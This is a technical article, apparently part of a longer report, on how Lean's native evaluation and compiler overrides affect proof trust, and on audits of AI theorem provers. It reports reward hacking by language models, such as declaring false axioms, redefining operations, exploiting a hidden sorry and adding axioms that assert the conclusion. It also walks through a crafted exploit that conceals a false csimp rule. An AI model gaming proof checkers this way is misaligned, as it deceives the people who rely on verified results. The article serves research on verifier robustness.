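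Lean has a matching axiom for numbers, `Lean.ofReduceNat`, but Inoue (2025), in *where is `Lean.ofReduceNat` used?*, reported never having seen it in an axiom list. Carneiro replied that he would remove it, because `Lean.ofReduceBool` can do the same job. For example, a tactic can run a function, get 37, and then use `Lean.ofReduceBool` to prove that the result equals 37. This runs the function twice, but Carneiro doubted that `Lean.ofReduceNat` could avoid that, because a tactic needs the result before it can write the rest of the proof.

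The design had a third axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, whose type is `True`, so it serves only as a marker. The definition of `Lean.reduceBool` refers to it, so it should appear in the axiom list of any proof that uses the function. `Lean.ofReduceBool` isn't a sufficient marker, because a proof can use the kernel's special rule without that axiom. For example, suppose two constants are equal by definition, but their compiled versions return different values. `Lean.reduceBool` then gives `true` for one and `false` for the other. Equal arguments must give equal results, so this yields a contradiction without `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

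The marker shows that a proof depends on compiled code, but not which code. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that accepting it means trusting both the compiler and "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", because compiler overrides can change what the code does. He considered the marker useful only for checking that a proof does *not* depend on native evaluation. The old design also made the kernel depend on the compiler, so a separate checker without access to Lean's compiler couldn't carry out step 3 and therefore couldn't check the proof.

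### Since Lean 4.29, the tactic runs the program

Breitner's *Heads up* (2026) announced the new design on 3 February 2026, when he was about to merge it. The developers had described the design in RFC 12216 (a "request for comments", their format for proposing a change), and pull request 12217 implemented it. It came too late for Lean 4.28.0, released on 17 February (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.28.0*, 2026), and appeared in Lean 4.29.0 on 27 March.

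The tactic now runs the program itself. Lean's documentation describes the function that does the work, `nativeEqTrue`. It takes an expression that stands for a truth value and contains no free variables, compiles it, runs it, and checks that the result is `true`. If so, it adds an axiom asserting that the expression equals `true`. For the shift claim, the outcome is roughly this:

```lean
axiom shift15._native.native_decide.ax_1 :
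    decide (∀ n : Nat, n < 2^15 → n >>> 15 = 0) = true

theorem shift15 : ∀ n : Nat, n < 2^15 → n >>> 15 = 0 :=
  of_decide_eq_true shift15._native.native_decide.ax_1
```

If the program returns `false`, the tactic fails and adds nothing.

The kernel no longer calls compiled code to check a `native_decide` proof. It treats the axiom added for each computation like any user-declared axiom, so the tactic's implementation must be trusted, unlike that of ordinary tactics. If a bug in `nativeEqTrue` made it add the axiom after a run that returned `false`, the kernel would still accept the theorem.

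Breitner's announcement shows the effect on the axiom list of a test theorem, `bv_axiomCheck`:

| Entries in the axiom list | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard axioms | all three | all three |
| Native evaluation | `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` | `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` |

The old list would have contained the same two extra entries whether the proof used one native evaluation or a hundred. The new list has a separate entry for each evaluation. Each entry's name includes the theorem and the tactic that produced it, and clicking the name in the editor leads to the place where the tactic ran.

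According to the Lean Language Reference, the separate axioms exist so that people can audit exactly what each one states. The manual's example is a proof by `native_decide` that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. A reader can display the axiom's type with `#check` and see that the theorem depends on this one sum. The theorem then has the form "if A, then T", where A is small and explicit. Someone who doubts A can check it with another program, or try to prove it by reduction and so remove the axiom.

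Breitner wrote that the change deprecated `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` and the machinery around them. According to the manual, the developers will eventually remove it, but they had not done so by August 2026. The manual for the first release candidate of Lean 4.34.0 still lists `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.ofReduceNat` among Lean's axioms, and it includes a definition that calls `Lean.reduceNat` directly and depends on `Lean.trustCompiler`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) doesn't list a removal among the breaking changes either. A file for these versions can therefore still call the functions directly, although `native_decide` no longer does. The newest version, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026), is a release candidate of 18 November. Its users can enter `#check Lean.ofReduceBool`, which gives an error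 if the developers have since removed the axiom.

### bv_decide and its certificates

For some finite claims, even compiled code can't try all the cases. Consider this statement about two 64-bit words, such as a processor keeps in its registers:

```lean
example (x y : BitVec 64) : (x &&& y) + (x ||| y) = x + y := by
  bv_decide
```

The operators `&&&` and `|||` combine the words bit by bit with "and" and "or". There are 2^128 pairs of words, more than 10^38, which is too many to check one by one. The tactic `bv_decide` uses an outside program instead. Lean (2024) introduced it in version 4.12.0 and mentioned an application to LNSym, an Amazon Web Services project that verifies cryptographic code written in ARM assembly.

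The tactic treats each bit as a true-or-false variable and writes the negation of the goal as a logical formula in these variables. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a possible counterexample, and the tactic fails. If no such values exist, the goal has no counterexample, so it is true.

The solver could be wrong about this, so it also has to produce a certificate. The certificate lists small logical steps that lead from the formula to a contradiction and notes which earlier steps each one uses. Checking these steps is routine, though finding them may take a long search. A function written in Lean checks the certificate, and its developers have proved in Lean that if it returns `true` for a formula and a certificate, then no values can make the formula true.

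The remaining step is to show that the function returns `true` for this formula and certificate. Reduction would be too slow for large certificates, so `bv_decide` runs the function natively. The per-computation axiom in Breitner's example records the result of such a run.

The reader doesn't need to trust the solver, because a wrong certificate fails the check. Users can save a certificate with the variant `bv_decide?` and prove the goal again later without a solver. When the developers discussed Breitner's change, Kim Morrison suggested attaching an explanation to each axiom, telling users that they don't need to trust the solver but do trust `bv_decide`'s verification code. This slightly overstates the trust required, because the kernel has checked a proof that the code's logical definition is correct. The reader has to trust only that the compiled version computes what this definition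 prescribes.

A failure of `bv_decide` is weaker evidence than a success. The tactic treats expressions it can't interpret as unknown bitvectors. Given a hypothesis that d equals `a ||| b` and an unknown function g, it treats `g d` and `g (a ||| b)` as unrelated and may report a counterexample in which they differ. This mistake can make it miss a true theorem but not prove a false one. Since Lean 4.34, users can call `bv_decide` from within another automated tactic, `grind`, which first works out that the two expressions are equal.

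### What native evaluation adds to the trusted base

Every native evaluation relies on Lean's compiler, the C compiler and the runtime, which manages memory and handles text and large numbers while the program runs. A mistake in any of these can make the program return `true` when reduction would give `false`.

Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a mistake of this kind in the runtime. The function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` mishandled requests for one byte of text at an astronomically large position. The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The release notes for 4.34.0 list two fixes to this function. One stops it from using memory the program has already released, and the other removes a mismatch between the function's logical definition and its runtime code.

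Ordinary proofs depend partly on the runtime too, because the official kernel uses it. Lean 4.34.0 also fixed a bug in how the runtime counts references to an object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could make the counter overflow and use that to make the official kernel accept a proof of `False`. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected, so rechecking the proof with one of them would have exposed the fraud. Rechecking can't expose a false result from native evaluation in this way, because the other checker receives the result as an axiom, with no proof term to check.

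*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents a new kernel that is written in Lean and comes with a proof of its consistency. De Moura, Lean's creator, writes that any bugs that still let it accept a false theorem are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, including the library for large numbers.

Compiler overrides in imported libraries also add to the trusted base. They are common even in Lean's own library. Since Lean 4.34, for example, the kernel and the compiler use different definitions of "and", "or" and "not" for truth values, because the compiler doesn't support the form that the kernel reduces fastest. This override uses `csimp`, so it comes with a proof that the two definitions agree. The axiom list doesn't name the overrides in the code that ran, so a reader who doesn't trace the program's calls has to trust the overrides in every imported library.

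This matters less for `bv_decide` than for `native_decide`, because `bv_decide` always runs the same checking function and only the formula and the certificate change. The Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy because the additional code is "fixed and vetted". With `native_decide`, whoever writes the proof chooses the program, and may also have written the decision procedure and the overrides it uses.

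## How can compiled code compute something other than its definition?

Lean lets compiler overrides replace a function's definition in compiled code because definitions that are easy to reason about are often far too slow to run. But if the definition and its replacement give different results, native evaluation can add a false axiom to a proof.

Natural numbers show why Lean needs two versions of some functions. In the logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. The Lean Language Reference compares this representation to a linked list whose length is the number. Addition follows two rules: n + 0 is n, and n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. These rules suit proof by induction, but a program that followed them would take a million steps to add a million to any number.

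Compiled code instead keeps small numbers in machine words and uses an arithmetic library for large ones. Lean's textbook on functional programming gives another example, the type `UInt32`. Logically, its elements are the natural numbers below 2^32, but a running program represents them as machine words.

The kernel's own arithmetic shortcuts apply only to the built-in type of natural numbers. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Rute asked whether the kernel would be slower on a renamed copy of this type. Carneiro replied that it would be extremely slow, because it would have to count in unary.

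### extern: code from another language

The attribute `extern` makes compiled code call a function from outside Lean, usually one in C. The core library uses it for addition. In simplified form, the definition looks like this:

```lean
@[extern "lean_nat_add"]
def Nat.add : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | n, .zero => n
  | n, .succ m => .succ (Nat.add n m)
```

The first line names the C function that compiled programs call, and the last two lines are the rules from the logic. Jam's understanding in *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?* (2021) was that the definition is inefficient but makes proofs much easier, and the external code makes programs fast.

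According to Lean's *Foreign Function Interface*, the Lean type determines the types in the C function. `lean_nat_add` therefore receives two numbers and returns one, each as a machine word. If the lowest bit of the word is 1, the word itself encodes a small number. Otherwise it is the address of a large number in memory. The C code has to distinguish these cases and detect when the sum of two small numbers does not fit in a word.

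Lean does not require evidence that the C code matches the Lean definition. An older edition of Lean's *Foreign Function Interface* warns that ensuring the two definitions are consistent "is up to the user".

### implemented_by: another Lean function

With `implemented_by`, the replacement is a second Lean function of the same type. Lean doesn't compile the original function, and every call in compiled code goes to the replacement.

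Lean's documentation illustrates this with a function that tests whether two arrays of numbers are equal. The logical definition compares the arrays' contents. The replacement first checks whether both arrays are at the same memory address and, if so, skips the comparison because they must be equal. But Lean's logic has no memory addresses. The replacement is therefore marked `unsafe`, which keeps it out of proofs, so nobody can prove in Lean that the two versions agree.

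For example, the core library function `Array.foldlM` goes through an array and updates a running result, such as a sum, at each element. In compiled code, Lean replaces it with `Array.foldlMUnsafe`. The two functions should behave identically, but Lean doesn't check this. The documentation states that a wrong replacement makes it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`.

### csimp: a replacement with a proof

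The safer attribute is `csimp`. A programmer attaches it to a theorem stating that two functions are equal, and the compiler then replaces each use of the first function with the second.

The core library does this for merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them. The file *Init.Data.List.Sort.Impl* has a tail-recursive version of the merging step, in which the recursive call is the last thing the function does. The compiler can turn such a recursion into a loop, so a long list doesn't overflow the stack. A `csimp` theorem states that this version equals the original. Theorems about sorting refer only to the original, so the developers can speed up the compiled version without revising those theorems, provided they prove that the new version equals the original.

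Lean's documentation lists similar replacements for many other list functions, including `map` and `filter`. The developers have also added replacements for the programs that decide claims about every number below a bound, like the one that overflowed the stack in Clune's experiment. According to The Lean Language Reference, running such a program for all numbers below two million no longer overflows the stack or takes quadratic time.

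### How one wrong value proves False

Suppose a file defines a constant `c` as `false`, but an override makes compiled code return `true` for it. The kernel can confirm that `c = false` by unfolding the definition. A user then calls `native_decide` to prove `c = true`. The tactic runs the compiled code, which returns `true`, and asserts the result as an axiom. The two equations together give `false = true`, which Lean's logic can refute, so `False` follows.

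The same argument works for a function whose compiled code is wrong on a single input. If the definition gives 6 and the compiled code gives 0, one can prove by reduction that the result is 6 and by native evaluation that it is 0.

Native evaluation is therefore sound only if, for every expression it evaluates, the compiled result agrees with the value in the logic. The replacement only has to be correct on the inputs it receives, so an error on negative numbers doesn't affect a calculation that never passes it one. Some errors only prevent a proof, because `native_decide` fails and adds no axiom if the compiled code crashes or returns `false` where the logical value is `true`.

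The condition takes a different form when programmers use `implemented_by` to supply code for opaque constants, whose definitions the kernel can't unfold. Carneiro explained in *soundness bug* (2023) that such a replacement does no harm as long as it acts like a pure function, which always gives equal results for equal inputs. The logic doesn't determine the constant's value, so the compiled result can't contradict it. But a proof that uses this result still assumes something that the definitions alone don't establish.

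A mismatch can also break an ordinary program that doesn't use native evaluation. In Carneiro's example, a constant is defined as 0, but its replacement returns 6. Lean accepts a proof that the constant is a valid position in an array of three elements, because position 0 is valid. The compiled program relies on that proof and reads position 6, which is outside the array.

### Wrong overrides in a user's own file

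The easiest way to create a mismatch is to define a function, use `implemented_by` to attach a replacement that does something else, and call `native_decide`. No release fixes this, because Lean is working as documented. In 2023, Carneiro considered every `implemented_by` effectively an axiom once native evaluation is involved, and held anyone who chooses a wrong one responsible for the contradiction. The comparison is apt, except that a user-declared axiom has a type that states the assumption, whereas `implemented_by` lets a user assume that two functions agree without writing that down.

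In *idea*, Meiburg (2025) proposed an option that would make `native_decide` fail if the program used any function with `implemented_by` or `extern`. He thought this might win over mathematicians who refuse proofs that use `native_decide`. Eric Wieser objected that it would rule out adding natural numbers. Meiburg then suggested allowing `extern` in projects written entirely in Lean and forbidding only `implemented_by`. But a Lean function can be given a name that foreign code can call, and Wieser pointed out that binding an `extern` function to that name has the same effect as `implemented_by`.

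Carneiro preferred to have Lean list every `extern` and `implemented_by` that a native evaluation used, much the way `#print axioms` lists axioms. Readers could then allow the ones that arithmetic needs and inspect the rest.

### Wrong overrides in a library

A proof can also exploit a mistake in somebody else's override instead of adding its own. On 22 December 2025, cmlsharp reported such a mistake in the core library in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (2025). `Array.foldl`, the ordinary version of the array function above, takes an optional position at which to stop. cmlsharp added up the array 1, 2, 3 with a stopping position of 5, which is past the end. The logical definition treats any position past the end as the end of the array and gives 6, but the compiled replacement returned the starting value, 0.

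Within an hour, Henrik Böving posted a fix, pull request 11774, that made the two versions agree by adopting the replacement's behaviour. cmlsharp questioned this choice because the companion function `foldr` seemed to stop at the end of the array, as did comparable functions in several other languages. The next morning GasStationManager reported that the AI coding tool Claude Code had found a crash in the corrected version. It occurred when the starting position was also past the end of the array but before the stopping position. It is unclear from the discussion which release first included the fix.

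cmlsharp suggested proving that the unsafe array functions match their definitions. There is an obstacle even if the code is right. The compiled version counts positions in a machine word, so it can only handle arrays of a limited size. Lean's documentation guarantees that every array is small enough, but nobody can prove this in the logic, which has no such limit. One could still prove that the two versions agree for every array below the limit. The guarantee about size would then be the only part left to trust.

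Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a string bug, which was another mismatch in Lean's own code. The developers fixed the bug in Lean 4.34.0.

Some conflicts are harder to notice because Lean's logic alone doesn't determine which answer is right. In *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), Weiyi Wang brought up a case in which the compiler was incompatible with the "cardinality model", one mathematical interpretation of Lean's logic. Mirek Olšák attributed the conflict to one unsafe `implemented_by`. Wang said the developers had fixed this instance but wanted a general way to prevent others. Someone who adds an override may check it carefully against the definition without considering which interpretations of the logic it excludes.

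### Compiler bugs and outside state

Even without a wrong override, the compiler can translate a correct definition into incorrect machine code. Lean (2025) replaced its compiler in version 4.22.0, released on 14 August 2025. A month later, Pîrlea (2025), in *Miscompilation (incorrect code) in new compiler*, reported that one function's behaviour depended on whether Lean had also compiled a similar function. The first function's definition didn't change, so at least one behaviour had to be wrong. He found the bug in every version from 4.22.0 to 4.24.0-rc1 and suspected an optimisation that reuses code. He did not report a proof of `False`, and nobody had identified the cause when he posted.

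Such a bug can make a false theorem provable only if the wrong result affects the final `true` or `false` of a native evaluation. But in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025), Robin Arnez defined a compiler bug as anything that lets someone prove `False` with `native_decide` when everything else is sound.

Compiled code can also differ from its definition when a function is pure in the logic but its compiled form depends on outside state, such as a random number. Cameron Zwarich addressed this problem in pull request 9631, which was still incomplete on 30 July 2025.

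### Carneiro's argument about extensions

In May 2025, Carneiro objected that native evaluation means trusting an open-ended set of extensions to the compiler. Any imported library, or the proof's own file, can add overrides, so even a reader who has examined Lean's compiler thoroughly doesn't know what else they would have to trust to accept the next proof.

Böving replied that this isn't true of `bv_decide`, because only overrides in Lean's core library can affect its checking code, and anyone can review those. Carneiro then raised the question of how a reader would know that a result really came from `bv_decide`, since the axiom list at the time had the same entry for every native evaluation. He suggested a separate entry for `bv_decide`, but Böving noted that anyone else could use it too. Carneiro agreed that the entry would help people keep track of honest proofs but wouldn't stop a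 dishonest author. He added that readers who accept a result because they ran the tactic and saw it produce that result are also trusting the elaborator and the rest of Lean.

He illustrated the problem with a `csimp` rule. His file defines a constant as `false` and states a supposed theorem that it equals `true`. The theorem's "proof" cites the theorem itself. Lean allowed this circularity because he had marked the theorem `unsafe`, and the compiler still accepted it as a `csimp` rule. The proof requirement meant to make `csimp` safer than `implemented_by` could therefore be bypassed. Wieser had already warned in March 2025 that `csimp` was unsafe. Kim Morrison thought the problem looked fixable but gave it low priority.

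Carneiro also made the rule local to one section of the file. According to Lean's documentation, a `csimp` theorem affects only code compiled after it. Inside the section, Carneiro defined a program that returns the constant, and Lean compiled it with the rule active. The rule stopped applying at the end of the section, but the compiled program still returned `true`.

He then looked for evidence in the ways that a suspicious reader might:

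- The program's definition refers to the constant, and the constant's definition is `false`.
- The program's axiom list is empty.
- Lean reports no `csimp` rule for either the program or the constant.
- The compiler's intermediate code returns `true`, without any record of why.

He also redefined `bv_decide` within the file to make a false theorem appear to be proved by that tactic.

In this small example, a reader could see from the definitions that the program should return `false`. With a mismatch like this one, `native_decide` in Lean 4.29 or later would add an axiom stating that the program equals `true`, which the reader could refute by unfolding two definitions. But people usually choose native evaluation for calculations too long for reduction, where this check isn't practical.

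Lean's stored files contain the compiled code but not the steps that produced it, so no outside tool can later work out which overrides the compiler used. Carneiro proposed that the compiler record each `csimp` theorem as it uses it. He compared this to `simp?`, a version of Lean's simplification tactic that reports which theorems it used. In his view, making the compiler trustworthy could be as simple as tracking the axioms behind each `csimp` proof and either banning `implemented_by` and `extern` or allowing only approved ones.

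### Which bugs the developers planned to fix first

On 30 July 2025, Zwarich wrote in the discussion Rute had started that he wanted a plan to fix all the known bugs in `native_decide`. He would prioritize bugs likely to come up when people use reinforcement learning with Mathlib over those that would probably take a deliberate attack. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and here the model is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof. A model that makes huge numbers of attempts can accidentally find a mismatch between compiled code and its definition, and the reward then makes it more likely to exploit that mismatch again.

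This order makes sense because people reach these bugs so differently. Carneiro's trick used a circular theorem, a local rule and a redefined tactic, all to hide something. Triggering the mistake in `Array.foldl` required only an ordinary library function, a stopping position past the end of an array and a call to `native_decide`.

Rute replied that wrong uses of `implemented_by` were the most likely cases, and that the developers already fixed them as soon as someone found one. The `Array.foldl` bug five months later fits this description, as it was fixed within an hour of being reported. But a quick fix helps only after someone reports the bug, and a model in training gets its reward whether or not anyone notices how it proved the theorem.

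## Do language models use these routes to pass the checker?

In at least one documented training run, a language model learned to pass its Lean check mostly by cheating, including by declaring false axioms. This is reward hacking, in which a trained model earns reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Audits of published proofs have found far less. In one set of 635, no proof relied on a user-declared axiom, and eleven used `native_decide`. Explaining the difference requires knowing what each model gained by passing, which parts of the file it controlled, and who chose the proofs that the auditors saw.

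### The LongCat training run

In March 2026 the Chinese company Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model with 560 billion parameters that writes Lean statements and proofs. Meituan trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that passed an automatic check (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026, *LongCat-Flash-Prover*).

The original check required the file to compile and its main theorem to match the given statement. The model could write the rest of the file freely, importing libraries, adding definitions and proving helper lemmas before the main theorem. Long proofs need some of this freedom. One of the model's methods is to split a hard theorem into lemmas and prove them one at a time.

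Around step 80 of training, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The team investigated and found that the model was cheating by using its control over the rest of the file. The quick spread is not surprising, because a file that assumes `False` can prove any theorem, while a real proof of one theorem rarely proves the next. Once a few such attempts had earned reward, the same trick could work on every problem in the training set.

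The team sorted the cheats into nine patterns and illustrated them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The problem is about a non-empty set of positive integers. Whenever the set contains n, it also contains every positive divisor of 2025^n - 15^n, and one has to show that it contains all positive integers. The patterns fall into three groups:

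- Four of them change what the theorem means. The file can give the theorem's name to a trivial statement, redefine an operation such as exponentiation, make divisibility always true, or alter a definition that the problem relies on. For example, replacing 2025 with 15 makes the difference 0, which every positive integer divides.
- Two add an assumption. The file can declare an axiom or an opaque constant that supplies the missing proof, or it can add a contradictory premise as a variable for the whole file.
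- Three keep Lean from checking the theorem properly. The file can stop Lean before it reaches the theorem, use metaprogramming to get around the normal process or hide errors, or turn off the safety checks that prevent a theorem from citing itself.

To catch these, the team wrote a program that turns each file into a syntax tree and compares it with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. Then they had a model from each run attempt 1,024 training problems. The model with the original reward had trained to step 100, and the one with the repaired reward had trained to step 96.

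| Requirement | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| It also keeps the target statement | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| It also passes the syntax-tree check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

With the original reward, the model seemed to solve nearly every problem. But 713 of the 999 files (71%) that passed the original check failed the syntax-tree check. Comparing the target statements had caught only four files, so nearly all of the cheating was outside those statements.

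The model trained with the original reward also produced fewer valid proofs than the other model, 286 compared with 499. Both runs started from the same point, so this gap opened in about 20 steps. The paper doesn't report how many valid proofs the model produced at step 80, so it's unclear whether the original run lost some ability or just stopped improving. Both are plausible, because a fake proof earned as much reward as a real one and was easier to write.

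The repair reduced cheating, but 203 of the 702 files from the repaired run still failed the syntax-tree check. Some are probably cheats, but others may be honest proofs. The check examines the form of a file, and people also define notation or write small macros for convenience.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not give a count for any of the nine patterns, so added axioms could account for most of the 713 rejected files or only a few. The paper shows that the model added axioms and had been rewarded for doing so.

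### The hidden sorry in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Several false proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model released with ProverBench, passed its checker without declaring an axiom. The gap in these proofs came from `apply?`, an ordinary Lean tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal. If no theorem finishes the proof, `apply?` shows its partial suggestions and closes the goal with `sorry` so that the user doesn't also get an unsolved-goal error.

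Lean is supposed to warn about this `sorry`. But DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which had a bug that suppressed the warning when the proof also contained a certain kind of type mismatch. According to Rute's summary in the Zulip Chat Archive, Lean then neither stored the theorem nor sent its proof to the kernel. The program that scored the model's attempts found no error and no `sorry`, so it counted the problem as solved.

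Other Lean users noticed within a day of the release. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Wang Jingting pointed out that both example proofs in an appendix of DeepSeek's report used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Auguste Poiroux then ran all of the company's published proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, in Lean 4.9.0 and found nothing wrong. Minutes later Pietro Monticone named one that relied on `apply?`. Poiroux had missed it because he was using the same buggy version of Lean as DeepSeek.

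Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs. One is for a miniF2F problem, and the other two are for problems in PutnamBench, a harder benchmark of Putnam problems. The two PutnamBench proofs come from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The bug affected Lean versions before 4.20.0.

This case is harder to detect by reading the proof than the LongCat run. An added axiom is visible in the file, but the DeepSeek proofs contained neither an axiom nor the word `sorry`, and Rute noted that even `#print axioms` would not have shown anything suspicious in that version. He thought the model had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean. He contrasted this with a simpler problem from his earlier work on a prover called Graph2Tac, where his team had failed to check for an axiom asserting `False`.

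Thomas Zhu suggested in the same discussion that `apply?` should stop closing goals it can't prove. Patrick Massot didn't want to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, but Zhu thought the change would help both. Rute agreed that the behaviour was confusing, because Lean doesn't show which tactic introduced a `sorry`. The feature is meant to help someone typing in an editor, who knows that the proof isn't finished, but it can be a loophole when only a scoring program checks the proof.

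### How often the hidden sorry turns up

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, August 2026) measured how much this loophole inflates scores. The paper tests a way of using existing provers without further training. A model proposes intermediate goals in English, then writes complete Lean proofs based on them. Each goal's score combines a model's rating of the goal with the share of its proofs that Lean accepts. The search spends more attempts on high-scoring goals but still tries others.

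For comparison, they also had each model write the same number of complete proofs. In both cases they appended `#print axioms` to every proof that compiled and reran it in Lean 4.15.0. They counted a proof as fake if its axiom list contained `sorryAx`. If the proof also contained a construction associated with the `apply?` bug, they removed it and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

The audit covered three models and four benchmarks, and found fake proofs only for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

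| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Relied on `sorryAx` | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs only | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Complete proofs only | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were fake. Going from 32 to 128 attempts at complete proofs seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of those gains passed the audit. With 32 attempts, search seemed to solve 14 more problems than complete proofs alone, but the real difference was seven.

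The search gives a goal a higher score when its fake proofs compile, so that goal attracts more attempts. This could multiply fake proofs even though the model isn't learning anything during the search. Vamshi and Yang think search could increase the number of fake proofs from a model that already produces them, but they don't attribute the counts to the search procedure. The PutnamBench results also come from a single run, and search found more genuine solutions too, so the proportion of fakes at 128 attempts was almost the same with both methods.

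The exploit didn't work on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks. The same model sometimes wrote attempts containing the suspicious constructions, but none both compiled and depended on `sorryAx`. For the physics problems, Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model knew too little about the subject to write the surrounding Lean code the exploit requires.

The paper found no `sorryAx` in any successful proof by the other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover. The axiom lists would also have shown any native evaluations and user-declared axioms, but the paper reports only on `sorryAx`, so the proofs may have contained the others.

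### Published proofs

The cleanest results come from proofs that developers chose to release. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, ICML 2026) audited 438 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. It applied a strict standard and a looser one that also permits the axioms that mark a use of native evaluation.

All 635 proofs met the looser standard, so none depended on `sorry` or on an axiom invented by the model. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs also met the strict standard. The remaining eleven, about 6% of the Kimina proofs, were the only ones that used `native_decide`.

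The result for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the `apply?` proof that Monticone found, since the audit included DeepSeek's solutions to the same part of miniF2F. One possible explanation is that Yang and colleagues checked the proofs with the library version that each prover had used. If this meant running Lean 4.9.0 for DeepSeek, the axiom list might not have shown the gap, as Rute had warned. DeepSeek may also have replaced the proof after the discussion.

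The audit was supposed to include a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, but the files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the reported score from the public files. This isn't evidence that the model cheated, and for their own audit, Vamshi and Yang ran a smaller Goedel model and found no hidden `sorry`.

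Yang and colleagues also compared the formal statements with the original problems, using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the miniF2F test set as possible mismatches. The model didn't choose these statements, so it wouldn't be responsible for any real mismatches. Similarity scores are a rough guide, although they report that their rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts found by hand.

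Most uses of `native_decide` in such proofs are probably harmless. GasStationManager, who started a discussion about them in December 2025, had seen the tactic in proofs by Kimina Prover, Claude Opus 4.5 and Harmonic's prover Aristotle, where it mostly settled small base cases. GasStationManager built an AI agent that looks for an ordinary proof of whatever `native_decide` had proved, and tried it on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and on a few of Kimina's miniF2F solutions. The agent eventually succeeded every time.

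*LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes an example of how trivial these uses can be. The model had to show that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 also divides the sum of the divisors of n. Its approach was to show that 8 and 3 each divide the sum, and it used `native_decide` to prove that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. This fact is obvious and can be checked without compiled code, but using `native_decide` makes the finished theorem depend on Lean's compiler.

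Kim Morrison responded to this habit by repeatedly asking the developers of such models to turn off `native_decide` by default. Morrison also hoped that new automation in Lean would prove small base cases efficiently with ordinary proofs, which would remove most of the reason to use `native_decide`.

### Models that may answer "uncertain"

*Do LLMs Game Formalization* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, cheat when they have to write axioms. Each of the 303 logic problems, written in English, has a few premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the premises prove the conclusion, refute it or leave it uncertain. The model translates the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation.

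An axiom in this setting is legitimate if it states one of the premises. A model could cheat by adding an axiom that isn't a premise, such as the conclusion itself, or by mistranslating a premise to make the proof easier. Lean would accept the proof in both cases. The researchers count an unfaithful translation as gaming only if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, so the definition depends on the translation's effect and not on the model's intent.

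When the models wrote the whole file in one pass and could choose their answer, they reported "uncertain" for 27% to 43% of the problems. Their definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then told the models to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another, but still let them report failure. To encourage cheating, a further test added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of a model reporting failure. The models still reported failure in 40% to 76% of these runs.

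Asking a model to prove both a conclusion and its negation is a useful test, because a faithful translation of consistent premises can't prove both. On the larger of the two datasets, models proved both for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, depending on the model and the instructions. Most of these problems were faulty, usually because their premises were contradictory. Removing the faulty ones left at most four.

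Kim and colleagues also examined 124 wrong answers and classified 95 as resting on faithful translations. The hint seemed to have some effect, since translations were unfaithful in 35% of the wrong answers with it and 16% without it, but those percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases. They concluded that there was no evidence of systematic gaming when the models wrote everything in one pass.

They acknowledge that their methods can miss some cases. Another language model did the classifying, and it overlooked a translation in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 had mentioned this interpretation and concluded "uncertain", but its final answer was "true".

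The results changed when the researchers split the task in two. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received these as fixed, together with the English problem, and had to write a complete file with a proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. After excluding two faulty problems, the researchers classified the other 105 cases:

| What the added axiom did | Cases |
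|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion | 59 |
| Supplied common-sense knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| Stated something with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| Created a contradiction | 12 |
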